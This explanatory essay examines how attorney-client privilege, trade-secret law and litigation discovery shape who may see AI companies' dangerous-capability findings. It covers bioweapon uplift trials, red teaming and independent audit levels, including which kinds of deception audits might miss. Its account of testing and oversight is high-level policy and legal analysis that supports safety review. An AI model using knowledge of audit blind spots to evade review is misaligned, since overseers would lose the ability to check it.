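# Legal privilege, trade secrets and litigation discovery as reasons to restrict AI safety findings

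## The findings, the outside advisors and the legal terms

Companies that develop advanced AI models conduct dangerous-capability assessments, in which they test whether a model can do things like help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and write up the results. Managers read the results first and decide who else may see them. There are three common legal reasons for restricting access. Showing an assessment to outsiders may destroy attorney-client privilege, the rule that keeps confidential communications between lawyer and client out of court. It may also weaken the company's claim that the contents are trade secrets. Finally, people who sue the company may obtain a written finding of danger.

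Legal privilege, trade secrets and litigation discovery fall under separate bodies of law, mostly American law for the companies at issue, and they apply to different parts of an assessment.

### What an assessment contains

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, publishes a summary of its tests with each release. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, begins with what the testers were looking for. The lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1, concerns a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known weapon. The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns a model that could stand in for the rare specialists needed to develop a new weapon. Much of the testing used a "helpful-only" version of the model, without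 the usual safeguards, because refusals would hide what the model can do.

The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, and Anthropic treats any score above 0.80 as notable. It scored 0.58 on virology questions with images, while human experts averaged 0.221. It did much worse at designing DNA fragments that get past DNA suppliers' screening, meeting every criterion for only one of ten pathogens. Biology experts tried to get dangerous help from the model and rated that help on a scale from 0 to 4. Their median rating was 2, meaning the help would save an expert meaningful time, while one chemist gave it a 0.

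Reaching a verdict from numbers like these takes judgement. Anthropic concluded that the model may cross CB-1, treated it as if it did, and found that it falls short of CB-2. The matching safeguards include classifiers that screen conversations in real time, controls on who may bypass them, rewards for people who report ways around them, and security against theft of the model.

The most direct test is an uplift trial, which compares people who have the model with people who do not. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes an Anthropic trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a full plan for acquiring a bioweapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The institute listed no such trial for the six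 other companies it reviewed, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In groups this small, one or two strong participants can shift the result, so outsiders need more than the headline score to check the conclusion. The records behind a published summary normally include the exact prompts, session transcripts, individual graders' marks, and perhaps staff disagreements about whether the model crossed the risk threshold.

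For legal purposes it helps to sort all this into three layers:

- **Facts about the model.** What it did in the test, how the participants scored, which safeguards failed.
- **Methods of testing.** The prompts, the rubrics, the tricks for getting a model to show its full ability.
- **Lawyers' analysis.** Advice on whether the finding triggers a duty to report, say, or how it would look to a jury.

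Recommended safeguards do not fit neatly into any of the three layers. An engineer's advice to delay a release is an ordinary business judgement, while a lawyer's advice to delay it to reduce liability belongs with the legal analysis. A single page can mix all three layers, which is one reason redaction, the removal of passages before a document goes to a wider audience, takes a lot of work.

### Who asks to read it

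Here, an outside advisor is anyone tasked with judging the company's safety who is not employed by it. These advisors can be in very different positions.

An independent director votes on the board and owes legal duties to the company but does not work there. A trustee is further removed from the company. The best-known example is Anthropic's Trust, which *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published by Anthropic, describes as an independent body of five trustees from fields such as AI safety and national security. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh the public interest against profit. It set up the Trust because this legal form does not make the directors accountable to anyone on the public's behalf. According to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trustees have broad power to request information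 reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose. The company may withhold some of it, for example to protect customer confidentiality or avoid plainly unreasonable expense. Neither example concerns legal privilege, but the wording allows other grounds. Trustees also work elsewhere. Zachary Robinson, whose departure as a trustee Anthropic announced, is chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a nonprofit.

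Members of an advisory council have less standing. They are outside experts whom a company consults, often without pay, and they have no vote. Their formal tie to the company may be little more than a confidentiality agreement.

A contracted evaluator does the testing or checks it, and can ask a developer for much more than a single report. METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous capabilities, ran a pilot exercise from February 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) records that each company gave it access to its most capable internal models. METR (2026) also received the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and assessed Anthropic's choice of what to redact. For an earlier review, METR had internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees.

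The last group is government institutes. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models in cooperation with developers.

Suppose a company runs an uplift trial on an unreleased model. People with no laboratory training work on one step in making a biological weapon, half using only the internet and half also using the model. The group with the model does clearly better. The testers write up the results and the method, and recommend delaying the release until a new filter works. The general counsel, the company's chief lawyer, attaches a memo on liability. Five outsiders then ask to read the report: an independent director, a trustee, an unpaid member of the advisory council, an evaluator under contract and an official at a government institute.

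All of this is plausible. Anthropic's CB-1 judgement closely resembles the finding, and such findings matter commercially. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model offered in two forms. One has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to all users, while the other is available on application to organisations doing beneficial work in those fields.

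### Privilege, and what it leaves open

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer that are made to get or give legal advice. A court cannot compel either of them to reveal those communications. The idea is that people will tell a lawyer the whole truth only if it stays confidential, and that lawyers who know the truth give better advice on how to obey the law.

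The leading case on corporate privilege is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). In 1976 accountants found that a foreign subsidiary of Upjohn, a drug maker, had paid foreign officials to win business. Upjohn's general counsel sent a confidential questionnaire to managers abroad, then he and outside lawyers interviewed them and some 33 other officers and employees. Upjohn voluntarily reported some of the payments, and the Internal Revenue Service demanded the questionnaires and interview notes. The appeals court had limited the privilege to communications with the senior people who direct the company's response to legal advice. The Supreme Court rejected that limit because the employees who know what happened are often more junior. By the same reasoning, what a junior tester tells an AI company's lawyers can be privileged.

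But the Court, quoting an earlier case, said the privilege extends "only to communications and not to facts". Nobody can make the client say what it told its lawyer, but the client may not refuse to disclose a relevant fact merely because it also told the lawyer. The tax authority remained free to question Upjohn's employees, and had already interviewed about 25 of them. Reading the lawyers' file would have been easier, but the justices did not think convenience was a good enough reason to allow it.

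In the running example, sending the report to the general counsel does not make the result secret. A plaintiff's lawyer can still question the lead tester under oath about whether the model helped the novices. It is harder to say whether the report itself is privileged, which depends largely on why the company had it written.

People also misread the rule in the other direction, taking the line about facts to mean that they can get the lawyer's own papers. McGuireWoods' *Upjohn's Potentially Ambiguous Statement Leads Another Litigant Astray* (2025) describes a case in a Colorado federal court, in which a former deputy sheriff cited that line when seeking the notes of the county lawyer who had investigated her complaint. Anyone who can get the facts in a lawyer's notes from a witness is free to do so, but that does not make the notes themselves available.

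Privilege law also varies from place to place. *Article V. Privileges (Rules 501-502)* (Elias, Muller, Rantanen and colleagues, 2026) reproduces Federal Rule of Evidence 501, under which federal courts develop privilege law case by case. In civil suits, however, the rule requires them to apply state privilege law to claims based on state law, as injury claims usually are. California or New York law may therefore determine whether an AI company's document is privileged, even in federal court.

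**Work-product protection** is a separate and weaker safeguard for material prepared because litigation is expected. It can cover the work of consultants as well as lawyers. Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, in *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)*, lets an opponent obtain this material by showing a substantial need for it and no way to get its equivalent without undue hardship. Even then, the court must protect the lawyer's impressions and theories about the case. In *Upjohn* the Court gave extra protection to a lawyer's notes of witnesses' oral statements because they reveal what the lawyer thought important, which a score sheet from a safety test does not.

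**Waiver** is the loss of privilege or protection, usually because the holder showed the material to someone outside the protected circle. Lawyers worry most about subject-matter waiver, in which disclosing one document also removes protection from undisclosed documents on the same subject. Under Rule 502, when a disclosure is made in a federal proceeding or to a federal agency, the waiver extends to undisclosed material only if the waiver was intentional, the disclosed and undisclosed material concern the same subject, and fairness requires considering them together. That limit would help with a report sent to the US government's institute. The provision does not mention disclosure to a private person, such as a member of an advisory council, and the five outsiders in the example are not all in the same legal position.

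Even an intact privilege does not cover communications that further a crime or fraud. In *United States v. Zolin* (1989), a dispute over tapes of conversations between the Church of Scientology and its lawyers, the U.S. Supreme Court explained that a client may speak freely about past wrongdoing but not seek help with future wrongdoing. An AI company can therefore ask its lawyer about its legal exposure over a model already on the market, but the privilege does not protect a request for help in deceiving a regulator about a test result. A judge may read the disputed papers in private before the opponent has proved fraud, if evidence supports a reasonable belief that the papers may show it, though the judge can still decline. *Understanding the Crime–Fraud Exception to the Attorney–Client Privilege and Work Product Immunity* notes that the exception also applies to work product.

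### Discovery and trade secrets

Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can compel the other to hand over documents and give testimony. Rule 26 allows discovery of any material that is relevant to a claim or defence, not privileged, and proportionate to the needs of the case, even if it would not be admissible at trial. A company that withholds a document as privileged must say so and describe the document well enough for the other side to contest the claim. Privilege can keep the contents of a safety report from a plaintiff, but it will not normally hide that the report exists.

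A company can't refuse to produce material in discovery just because it is confidential, but it can ask the judge for a protective order limiting who may see the material and how they may use it. The judge needs good cause to grant one, and trade secrets are among the information Rule 26 specifically allows an order to protect. A typical order might let the plaintiff's lawyers and experts read the testing methods but keep them from the public and from competitors.

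The United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021) defines a trade secret, in essence, as information that has economic value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable measures to keep secret. The Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))*, an instruction for juries in the federal courts of California and other western states, lists actual secrecy as a separate element. An AI company's prompts and rubrics may well qualify, since a rival could save months by copying them. The mere fact that a model helps novices less obviously has that kind of value.

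The definition requires reasonable measures to keep the information secret, but it allows some other people to know it. Under the same statute, a person who learns a secret under a duty to keep it and then discloses it without consent commits misappropriation. That provision would make little sense if every confidential disclosure ended the secret's legal protection. Companies routinely share trade secrets with suppliers and contractors under such a duty.

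If the company gives the council member the whole file under a confidentiality agreement, the general counsel's memo may lose its privilege even if the member tells no one, because showing it to someone outside the privileged relationship can be enough to waive it. The testing methods can remain trade secrets because the agreement binds the member to keep them confidential. If the test results were never privileged, a plaintiff can demand them in discovery whether or not the member has seen them.

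Sharing the report does give a plaintiff more to look for. If the member writes back urging the company to delay the release, that letter is a new and probably awkward document. But a plaintiff can still seek the original report if the company refuses to share it with the member. To prevent that, the company would have to leave the finding unwritten, and even then the testers could be called to testify about what they saw.

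## Three positions on who should see the findings

Few people would defend leaving a dangerous finding unwritten, but opinions differ on how a company should handle it. Some lawyers want it written up under a lawyer's direction and shown to as few people as possible. Auditors and many safety researchers want the company to show it to independent reviewers bound by confidentiality agreements. Others, including several members of Congress, want to change the law so that sharing a finding hurts a company less in court.

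### Restrict: let lawyers run the sensitive tests

*Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems* sets out the first position in most detail. Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke, three lawyers from the firm Luminos.Law, wrote the article in 2024 for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. It is about red teaming, in which testers attack a model with hostile inputs to provoke harmful outputs. Many dangerous-capability assessments include some red teaming.

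They regard red teaming as essential but worry about the records it creates. Done properly, it leaves a long record of messages between testers, notes on each step, attempted fixes and conclusions. A plaintiff would want all of this as evidence that the company knew about a flaw. The company is in the worst position if it ran the test and can't show that it acted on the result. Companies therefore have a reason to write less down, and privilege is supposed to remove that reason.

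A court would first ask why the company gathered the information. Most courts weigh the legal and non-legal aims behind a communication and protect it if the main aim was to get legal advice. Some tests easily fit this standard because a lawyer can judge the results, such as whether a model's output is too close to a copyrighted text or whether a hiring tool's answers break discrimination law. Testing a model's general performance raises no such legal question, and Eichen and colleagues warn that routinely involving lawyers in it may weaken the claim to privilege.

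One proposal is to split testing between two teams. One team tests for business reasons, and the company accepts that a court may order it to hand over the results. The other works under a lawyer, looks only for legal risks, and ties each result in its reports to a legal consequence. The proposal is modeled on two parallel investigations into a data breach at the retailer Target, where the court protected the one led by lawyers.

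The next step is to bring in outside counsel, because courts accept claims of privilege more readily for outside lawyers than for a company's own. The safest arrangement is for the outside lawyers to do the testing themselves. If they need specialists, courts have sometimes extended privilege to experts who translate technical matters for a lawyer. To rely on this, the outside law firm should hire the testers and direct their work, under an engagement letter stating that the testers are helping the firm give legal advice. The lawyers should also record how they relied on the findings and avoid the vendor that did the company's business testing. An evaluator hired on these terms works for the company's lawyers and isn't checking the company on the public's behalf.

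Sharing privileged communications within a company can also destroy privilege. Courts have held that a company may share them only with employees whose duties reasonably require them. Eichen and colleagues therefore advise keeping the group as small as possible, recording who has access and forbidding recipients to pass the material on. The group should be people who deal with the legal risks found in testing, which could easily exclude a researcher designing safeguards for the next model.

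The advice on disclosure outside the company is the strictest. Voluntarily giving material to a regulator can waive privilege, and even a summary may expose the full report behind it. A court deciding how far the waiver reaches would consider whether the company disclosed for tactical advantage, whether it released only the favourable parts and how much detail it disclosed. The authors consider it safest to disclose nothing from the red teaming to regulators or the public, or to keep any disclosure minimal and high-level, without specific findings, results or conclusions. Rule 502's limit on subject-matter waiver would make disclosure to a federal agency somewhat less risky.

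If the company in the running example had followed this advice, an outside law firm would have commissioned the uplift trial, and probably none of the five outsiders would read the full report. The independent director would have the best claim to it, but Eichen and colleagues wrote their need-to-know rule with employees in mind. The trustee, the council member and the government official might get a general statement that the company had tested the model and was addressing the risks.

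No court had ruled on privilege for AI red teaming when the authors wrote. They thought privilege would probably cover testing that a lawyer directs in order to advise on compliance with the law, but they offered no guarantee. They also accepted that privilege does not cover the facts themselves, and that opposing lawyers can question even employees who know those facts only from a privileged report.

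A more general defence of restriction is that privilege encourages candour. An engineer who thinks a filter is inadequate may say so bluntly to the general counsel, who can then tell the chief executive outright that releasing the model would be reckless. If they expect a jury to read the exchange, the engineer may soften the warning or make it by telephone, and management then knows less about its own model. Outsiders who win access to the file would be reading documents whose writers expected disclosure.

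This is a serious argument, and people outside the legal profession make a version of it too. Sean McGregor founded the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms caused by AI. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) asks why companies have not contributed more to such catalogues. Companies understand their own failures best, but a detailed and honest account of what went wrong is the kind of evidence a plaintiff's lawyer looks for. The legal risk grew after a jury found Meta and Google liable in March 2026 in a trial over social media addiction. According to McGregor, many companies instead collect bug reports and user complaints, which serve some of the same purposes without using the words "harm" or "incident".

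McGregor advises companies to collect information about incidents internally and have their own lawyers turn it into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. For example, a requirement to block a certain kind of laboratory advice need not describe the session that prompted it. In the IAPP article, Eichen and colleagues want legal and business testing kept apart to protect the privilege, while McGregor wants legal and engineering departments to work more closely together so that the lessons are applied to the product. A company would struggle to do both with the same finding, because an instruction to engineers looks much more like ordinary business than legal advice.

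### Share: let independent reviewers see the full record

McGregor also co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), the fullest case for giving outsiders access. The paper proposes that independent experts check AI companies' safety claims and practices, with deep and secure access to non-public information. Its 48 authors come from auditing groups, universities and think tanks, and not all of them endorse every claim.

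Brundage and colleagues see a conflict of interest when the company that decides whether a model is safe enough to release is also racing to release it. Its managers may press safety staff to narrow a test or sign off early, and close-knit teams can talk themselves out of their doubts. Publishing more would not solve this, because much of the relevant detail takes expertise to interpret and some of it should stay confidential. Companies already withhold details of how they think attackers might use a model to make weapons. Brundage and colleagues therefore agree with the lawyers that the public should not read everything, but disagree with them about whether independent reviewers should.

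They also object to letting the company choose what its reviewers see. A reviewer who correctly assesses that material can still draw the wrong conclusion about the company, a mistake that Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. For example, an auditor might correctly conclude that the public version of a model is well guarded, but staff or selected customers may use a riskier version. A later change to a filter can also make a sound test result misleading. These mistakes can happen without anyone lying. In the running example, an evaluator who received only the model with its new filter might truthfully report that it gave novices little help, and never learn about the original trial.

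How much a reviewer can rule out depends on access. Brundage and colleagues describe four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs:

| Level | Usual length | What reviewers can examine | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one model, some internal information | Gaps between written policy and practice, any deliberate concealment |
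| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Safety documents, decision records, samples of test logs, staff in several departments | Problems outside the sample, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Any system or decision, plus internal communications about safety | Extremely sophisticated deception |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The whole organisation, with tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections | Evasion techniques that nobody has foreseen |

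They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for developers at or near the state of the art, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible.

The proposed confidentiality protections come from other industries, where companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, prospective buyers and testing laboratories under strict terms. An AI company could make reviewers sign nondisclosure agreements, hold them liable for leaks and have them work on its premises or on monitored devices. It could also split the material so that no single reviewer sees all of it. In mergers, "clean teams" read a rival's secrets but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict, and the same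 arrangement could work for AI reviews. Technical methods are less mature. OpenMined, a group that builds privacy software, has tested a system with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute that protects both the model and the test questions, but only on small models outside commercial use.

The proposals on independence are demanding as well:

- Lead auditors should own no shares in the company, and their pay should not depend on the result.
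- Auditors should choose their own methods and be free to widen the inquiry when they find something.
- If the company refuses access without adequate justification, they should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

Brundage and colleagues have in mind scandals such as Enron and Wirecard, where auditors depended heavily on large clients. They worry about letting a company choose its auditor even when the auditor's pay is fixed, because the auditor may want to be hired again.

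The board, the relevant executives and sometimes regulators would get the full audit report. Other employees and relevant government bodies could get a lightly redacted version, and the public would get a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair. An arbitrator could settle disputes over redaction. Companies can most easily dispute access for people who don't fit neatly into any of these groups, such as a trustee or an unpaid council member.

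Contracts and clean rooms address worries about trade secrets and leaks well, but they do little to prevent waiver of privilege. Brundage and colleagues list privacy law, trade-secret protection and export controls as legal obstacles, but not attorney-client privilege. That omission would matter if companies took the IAPP advice, because the frankest account of a model's dangers might then be in a law firm's files, and an auditor at the third level would want to read it. A supporter of sharing could reply that companies should never put safety findings there, since an ordinary safety document has no privilege to lose when an auditor sees it.

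That would still leave companies afraid of being sued. Brundage and colleagues think an audit can help the company, because it documents reasonable care before any harm occurs. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* describes the same disagreement over a proposed system for reporting AI incidents. Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst, warned that reporting could invite litigation. Jeanmarie, of the Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, expected a well-designed system to reduce the risk, because a company that learned from reported incidents and made improvements would have evidence of due diligence. If a company reported a danger and then did nothing, however, its report would be evidence of neglect.

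Some supporters of outside review would make it compulsory. Farley and Lansang (2025) argue in *AI Auditing*, a student note in a Harvard law journal, that government should mandate audits by professional auditors who follow established standards under government oversight. A mandate would deal with companies that decline to take part, but it would not by itself settle what happens to privilege when auditors read a lawyer's memo.

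### Change the law: make sharing safer

If companies withhold findings because sharing them creates legal risk, a legislature could remove that risk. Supporters of this position want a statutory shield, a law that keeps specified safety information out of court or public records so that companies will produce and share it.

Supporters of confidential reporting often start from aviation. In CircleID's *SAFE for Whom?*, a pilot describes reporting an incident through the US aviation safety reporting system. The report went to NASA, which had no power to punish anyone. The system protected the pilot's identity and gave limited immunity for an inadvertent violation. The pilot argues that people volunteer their mistakes when they believe doing so will make things safer, including for themselves.

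Two policy groups have proposed something similar for AI. The Federation of American Scientists wants a voluntary federal hub for AI incident reports, modelled on the aviation system and the public list of software vulnerabilities. *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025), a memo from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), stresses the need for confidentiality backed by law. Existing AI incident databases lack this, and in ARI's view they mostly collect incidents that have already been in the news. ARI would let contributors reveal their identity only to the hub's staff, and would require as little information from them as possible.

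The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) goes further and addresses privilege directly. Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives as H.R. 9477 on June 25, 2026. It would require developers of models that the Commerce Department designates as risky to report certain incidents and capabilities to the department within seven days. The reportable capabilities include those that could materially help people develop or use biological weapons by giving them abilities they would otherwise lack, so the finding in the running example could well qualify.

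In return for reporting, the developer would get several kinds of protection:

- Submitting information would not waive attorney-client privilege, work-product protection or trade-secret protection.
- Nobody could obtain the report in discovery or use it as evidence against the developer. The same would go for material that the company created solely to prepare the report.
- The public could not get the information through federal or state open-records laws.
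- Government bodies could not use it to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action.

Despite the last protection, agencies could still use the information to prevent a risk to public safety and to enforce the reporting duty itself, with penalties of up to $2 million for each day of a continuing violation. It may be hard to distinguish preventing a risk from regulating the company that created it. For example, if officials delayed a model's release because of what a report showed, they would describe the order as prevention, but the company could argue that it was regulation.

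The bill would also leave many of the original documents unprotected. The testers in the running example wrote their report to help management decide on a release, not solely for the Commerce Department. A plaintiff could probably still seek it in discovery, and the bill expressly preserves liability that someone can prove with independently obtained information. The protections apply to reports to the department, which may pass them to other agencies. This would help the government official among the five outsiders, and congressional leaders would hear about the report too. The director, the trustee, the council member and the contracted evaluator would gain nothing directly.

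Other proposals tie legal protection to outside checks. Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification of AI, backed California's SB 813, under which companies could volunteer for certification in exchange for some protection from liability. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that the bill had stalled and that Fathom planned to bring back a refined version with a different form of legal protection. To get the protection, a company would have to show the verifier that it met a heightened standard of care.

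Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would make audits compulsory and give the immunity to the auditor. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, large developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in revenue, would each have to hire a federally licensed auditor and give it sufficient access to company materials. The auditor would report to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and would be immune from claims over losses caused by a model it had audited. In July 2026 the two introduced the audit and transparency provisions as a separate bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

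Brundage and colleagues point out that auditors usually have far less money than developers, so without immunity, the fear of a ruinous lawsuit could deter them from auditing the riskiest models. Companies can also suspend the accounts of independent researchers who probe a model without permission, or threaten them with legal action. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* describes a March 2024 open letter in which more than 350 researchers and advocates asked for a safe harbour for such work. Neither immunity nor a safe harbour would stop a plaintiff from obtaining a company's own test results.

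Brundage and colleagues support a narrow safe harbour for auditors and researchers who act in good faith, but they are wary of shielding developers. A broad shield in return for a shallow audit would, in their words, give companies "something for nothing". They see the best case for shielding a developer when a user deliberately misuses a model and even the best safeguards could not plausibly have stopped it, which could be true of some biological attacks. That case would not cover a company that found a serious weakness in its filter and released the model anyway.

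McGregor expects powerful companies to mount political resistance if governments try to collect data that could increase the companies' liability, and suggests that governments begin with security incidents, which they have long collected reports on. Reports of theft or hacking would be useful, but a safety team's finding that an ordinary user could get help with a weapon might not count as a security incident.

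### The disputed questions

The three positions give different answers to six questions.

1. Does privilege attach to a dangerous-capability assessment? Eichen and colleagues think it probably can if a lawyer directs the work in order to give legal advice. If the company's main purpose was to decide whether to release a model, there may be no privilege to protect.
2. Does sharing waive it? The answer may be different for a director and an unpaid council member, and a waiver might reach one document or everything on the same subject.
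3. Do trade secrets survive sharing? Supporters of outside review rely on nondisclosure agreements and controlled access. Those have to satisfy a court as well as the company's engineers.
4. Do written findings raise liability? A plaintiff can use them to prove that the company knew of a danger, and the company can use them to show that it took care. A great deal may depend on what it did next.
5. Does control by lawyers degrade safety work? It may encourage candour, but it can also keep findings from the people who could fix the problem, and push testers toward questions that suit a legal defence.
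6. Would a statutory shield help? It would if fear of litigation is what keeps findings locked up. Companies that withhold them to avoid embarrassment or a delayed release would have little reason to share more.

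## Whether a dangerous-capability assessment is privileged at all

Sharing a document can waive privilege only if the document was privileged in the first place. Judge Sidney Stein (2026) relied on that rule in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* when he set aside a finding that OpenAI had waived privilege by telling its opponents why it deleted two sets of pirated books. OpenAI had said that nobody was using them, which revealed no legal advice. Lawyers who object that showing an assessment to a trustee would waive privilege must therefore first show that the assessment is privileged.

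A company can easily make an assessment a confidential communication with a lawyer by sending it to the general counsel and restricting access. Showing that the assessment had a legal purpose is harder, because companies test models to decide whether to release them and which safeguards to build, as well as to find out whether anyone could sue them.

### The purpose tests

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, requires legal advice to be a communication's main purpose for privilege to apply. Its decision in *In re Grand Jury* (2022) arose from a criminal investigation in which a company and its law firm withheld some documents. The trial court found that the documents' main purpose was tax advice, not legal advice, and held both the company and the firm in contempt. It let the firm black out tax-related legal advice, according to Privacy World's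 *Supreme Court Dismisses Case Involving Attorney-Client Privilege Issues* (2023). A judge can therefore protect part of a mixed document and release the rest.

The company and the law firm argued for the looser test that courts use for work product. The Ninth Circuit rejected it, partly because it would encourage companies to "add layers of lawyers to every business decision" as protection against later lawsuits. The court also cited another court's warning that taxpayers should not get extra protection by having a lawyer do an accountant's work. The same objection applies to an AI company that pays a law firm to run a test its own safety team would normally run.

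The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. applies privilege more broadly. In *In re Kellogg Brown & Root, Inc* (Kavanaugh, 2014), Harry Barko alleged that the defence contractor KBR, his former employer, had inflated its costs and taken kickbacks in wartime Iraq, and he asked for the files of its internal investigation. The trial judge ordered KBR to produce them, reasoning that it had investigated to satisfy defence regulations and its own policy. The appeals court threw out that order, holding that privilege applies if legal advice was "one of the significant purposes" of an investigation, even if the company had other purposes too. Kavanaugh, who wrote the opinion, pointed out that a company acting for two reasons may have no single primary one.

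Kavanaugh also rejected several technical objections to the privilege claim. In-house lawyers could run the investigation without outside counsel, and employees who were not lawyers could conduct interviews at the lawyers' direction. The interviewers did not have to use "magic words" about legal advice. By the same logic, an AI company's testers could act as its lawyers' agents, provided the lawyers really needed the results to give legal advice.

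The Ninth Circuit saw merit in Kavanaugh's version but left open whether to adopt it. It thought the difference would matter only in truly close cases, such as when the legal and business purposes are equally significant. It also noted that Kavanaugh was writing about the very specific setting of internal investigations. The Supreme Court agreed to hear the Ninth Circuit case but dismissed it on January 23, 2023, two weeks after oral argument, as Greenberg Traurig's *'If It Ain't Broke, Don't Fix It'* recounts. Bloomberg Law's *High Court Attorney-Client Punt Leaves Cyber Lawyers Wondering* (2023) reported that the dismissal left cybersecurity lawyers unsure which communications about a breach they could protect.

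For work-product protection, a court instead looks at all the circumstances and decides whether someone created the document because of expected litigation and would not have created it in substantially similar form otherwise. Litigation need not be the main motive, but some litigation must be in prospect, which is a serious obstacle to protecting an assessment that a company runs before anyone has used the model.

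California has its own rule, which matters because federal courts apply state privilege law to injury claims brought under state law. In *Costco Wholesale Corp. v. Superior Court* (2009), the California Supreme Court looked at the dominant purpose of the relationship between lawyer and client, rather than the purpose of each message. Costco had hired an outside lawyer to advise whether some of its managers were entitled to overtime pay. She interviewed managers and wrote an opinion letter. The trial court ordered Costco to produce the factual parts of the letter, but the state supreme court held that privilege covered all of it and that the judge could not order Costco to reveal it to check whether it was privileged.

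*Costco* gives a law firm's own report on an AI model more protection than the federal tests do, but it offers much less to an ordinary report by the company's testers. An older California case, *D.I. Chadbourne, Inc. v. Superior Court* (1964), covers reports that an employer requires from its staff. If the employer had several purposes, the dominant one determines whether the report is privileged. A company that requires a written assessment before every release, and uses it to decide whether to release, will struggle to argue that its dominant purpose was legal.

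### Reports on data breaches

The closest precedents come from cybersecurity. After a breach, a company's lawyers often hire specialists to examine the technical system, explain how the attackers got in and recommend repairs, which the company needs whether or not anyone sues. In four well-known cases, plaintiffs demanded the results, and only one company was able to withhold most of its material.

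That company was Target, and Eichen and colleagues modeled their two-team proposal on its two parallel investigations. After thieves stole customers' card data in 2013, one team from Verizon investigated for the payment card companies, and Target did not claim privilege over that work. A separate Verizon team worked for Target's lawyers, who needed to understand the breach to advise the company and defend it in court. A federal court in Minnesota read the disputed documents in 2015 and protected nearly all of the second team's work, noting that the plaintiffs could learn how the breach happened from the first investigation. But it ordered Target to produce emails in which the chief executive updated the board, because they dealt with business matters. An AI company's safety briefing to its directors might not be privileged either.

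Capital One, a bank, already had a contract with the security firm Mandiant when a hacker took data on about 100 million people in 2019. The bank's outside lawyers then signed a new agreement with Mandiant for much the same services, but with Mandiant reporting to them. The bank first paid Mandiant from a retainer classed as a business expense. It later gave Mandiant's report on the breach to about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant. In 2020, a federal court in Virginia concluded that Mandiant would have written essentially the same report without any threat of litigation, and ordered the bank to hand it over.

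Clark Hill, itself a law firm, also lost its claim of privilege. A client, the Chinese businessman and dissident Guo Wengui, sued it after hackers obtained his confidential information. The firm said it had run two investigations, one by its usual security contractor for business reasons and one by the consultancy Duff & Phelps for its outside lawyers. In 2021, a federal judge in Washington, D.C., did not accept this account. The Duff & Phelps report seemed to be the only written record of the breach, and the firm had shared it with its own leaders, its IT staff and the FBI. The report also gave detailed advice on improving security. The judge concluded that the firm had wanted cybersecurity expertise rather than legal advice.

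After a security alert at Rutter's, a Pennsylvania convenience store chain, outside lawyers hired Kroll to investigate. The contract described the job as finding out whether someone had compromised sensitive data and, if so, how much. A company witness testified that he had not expected lawsuits at the time and that Kroll would have done the work anyway. In 2021 a federal court ordered Rutter's to produce Kroll's report. The court reasoned that a company can hardly be preparing for litigation over a breach when it does not yet know whether one happened, and that the report mainly contained facts.

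These trial court rulings do not bind other courts, and *Capital One* concerned only work-product protection. Still, Capital One, Clark Hill and Rutter's all hired specialists through a law firm and failed to protect the specialists' reports. Target succeeded because it ran a real business investigation alongside the lawyers' one. An AI company that copied Target could protect what its lawyers learned and thought, but it would probably still have to disclose the safety team's own report, including the finding that the model helps novices.

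### Internal investigations

Companies have had more success claiming privilege when their lawyers were investigating suspected wrongdoing. The leading recent case is *In re FirstEnergy Corp.* (2025), from the federal appeals court that covers Ohio. Prosecutors had alleged that about $60 million from FirstEnergy, an electricity company, went to a scheme run by the speaker of the Ohio House in return for a law to rescue two nuclear plants. The company and an independent committee of its board each had outside lawyers investigate. Shareholders asked for the files in a lawsuit, and the trial court ordered FirstEnergy to produce them, largely because it had used the investigations for business purposes such as decisions about its executives.

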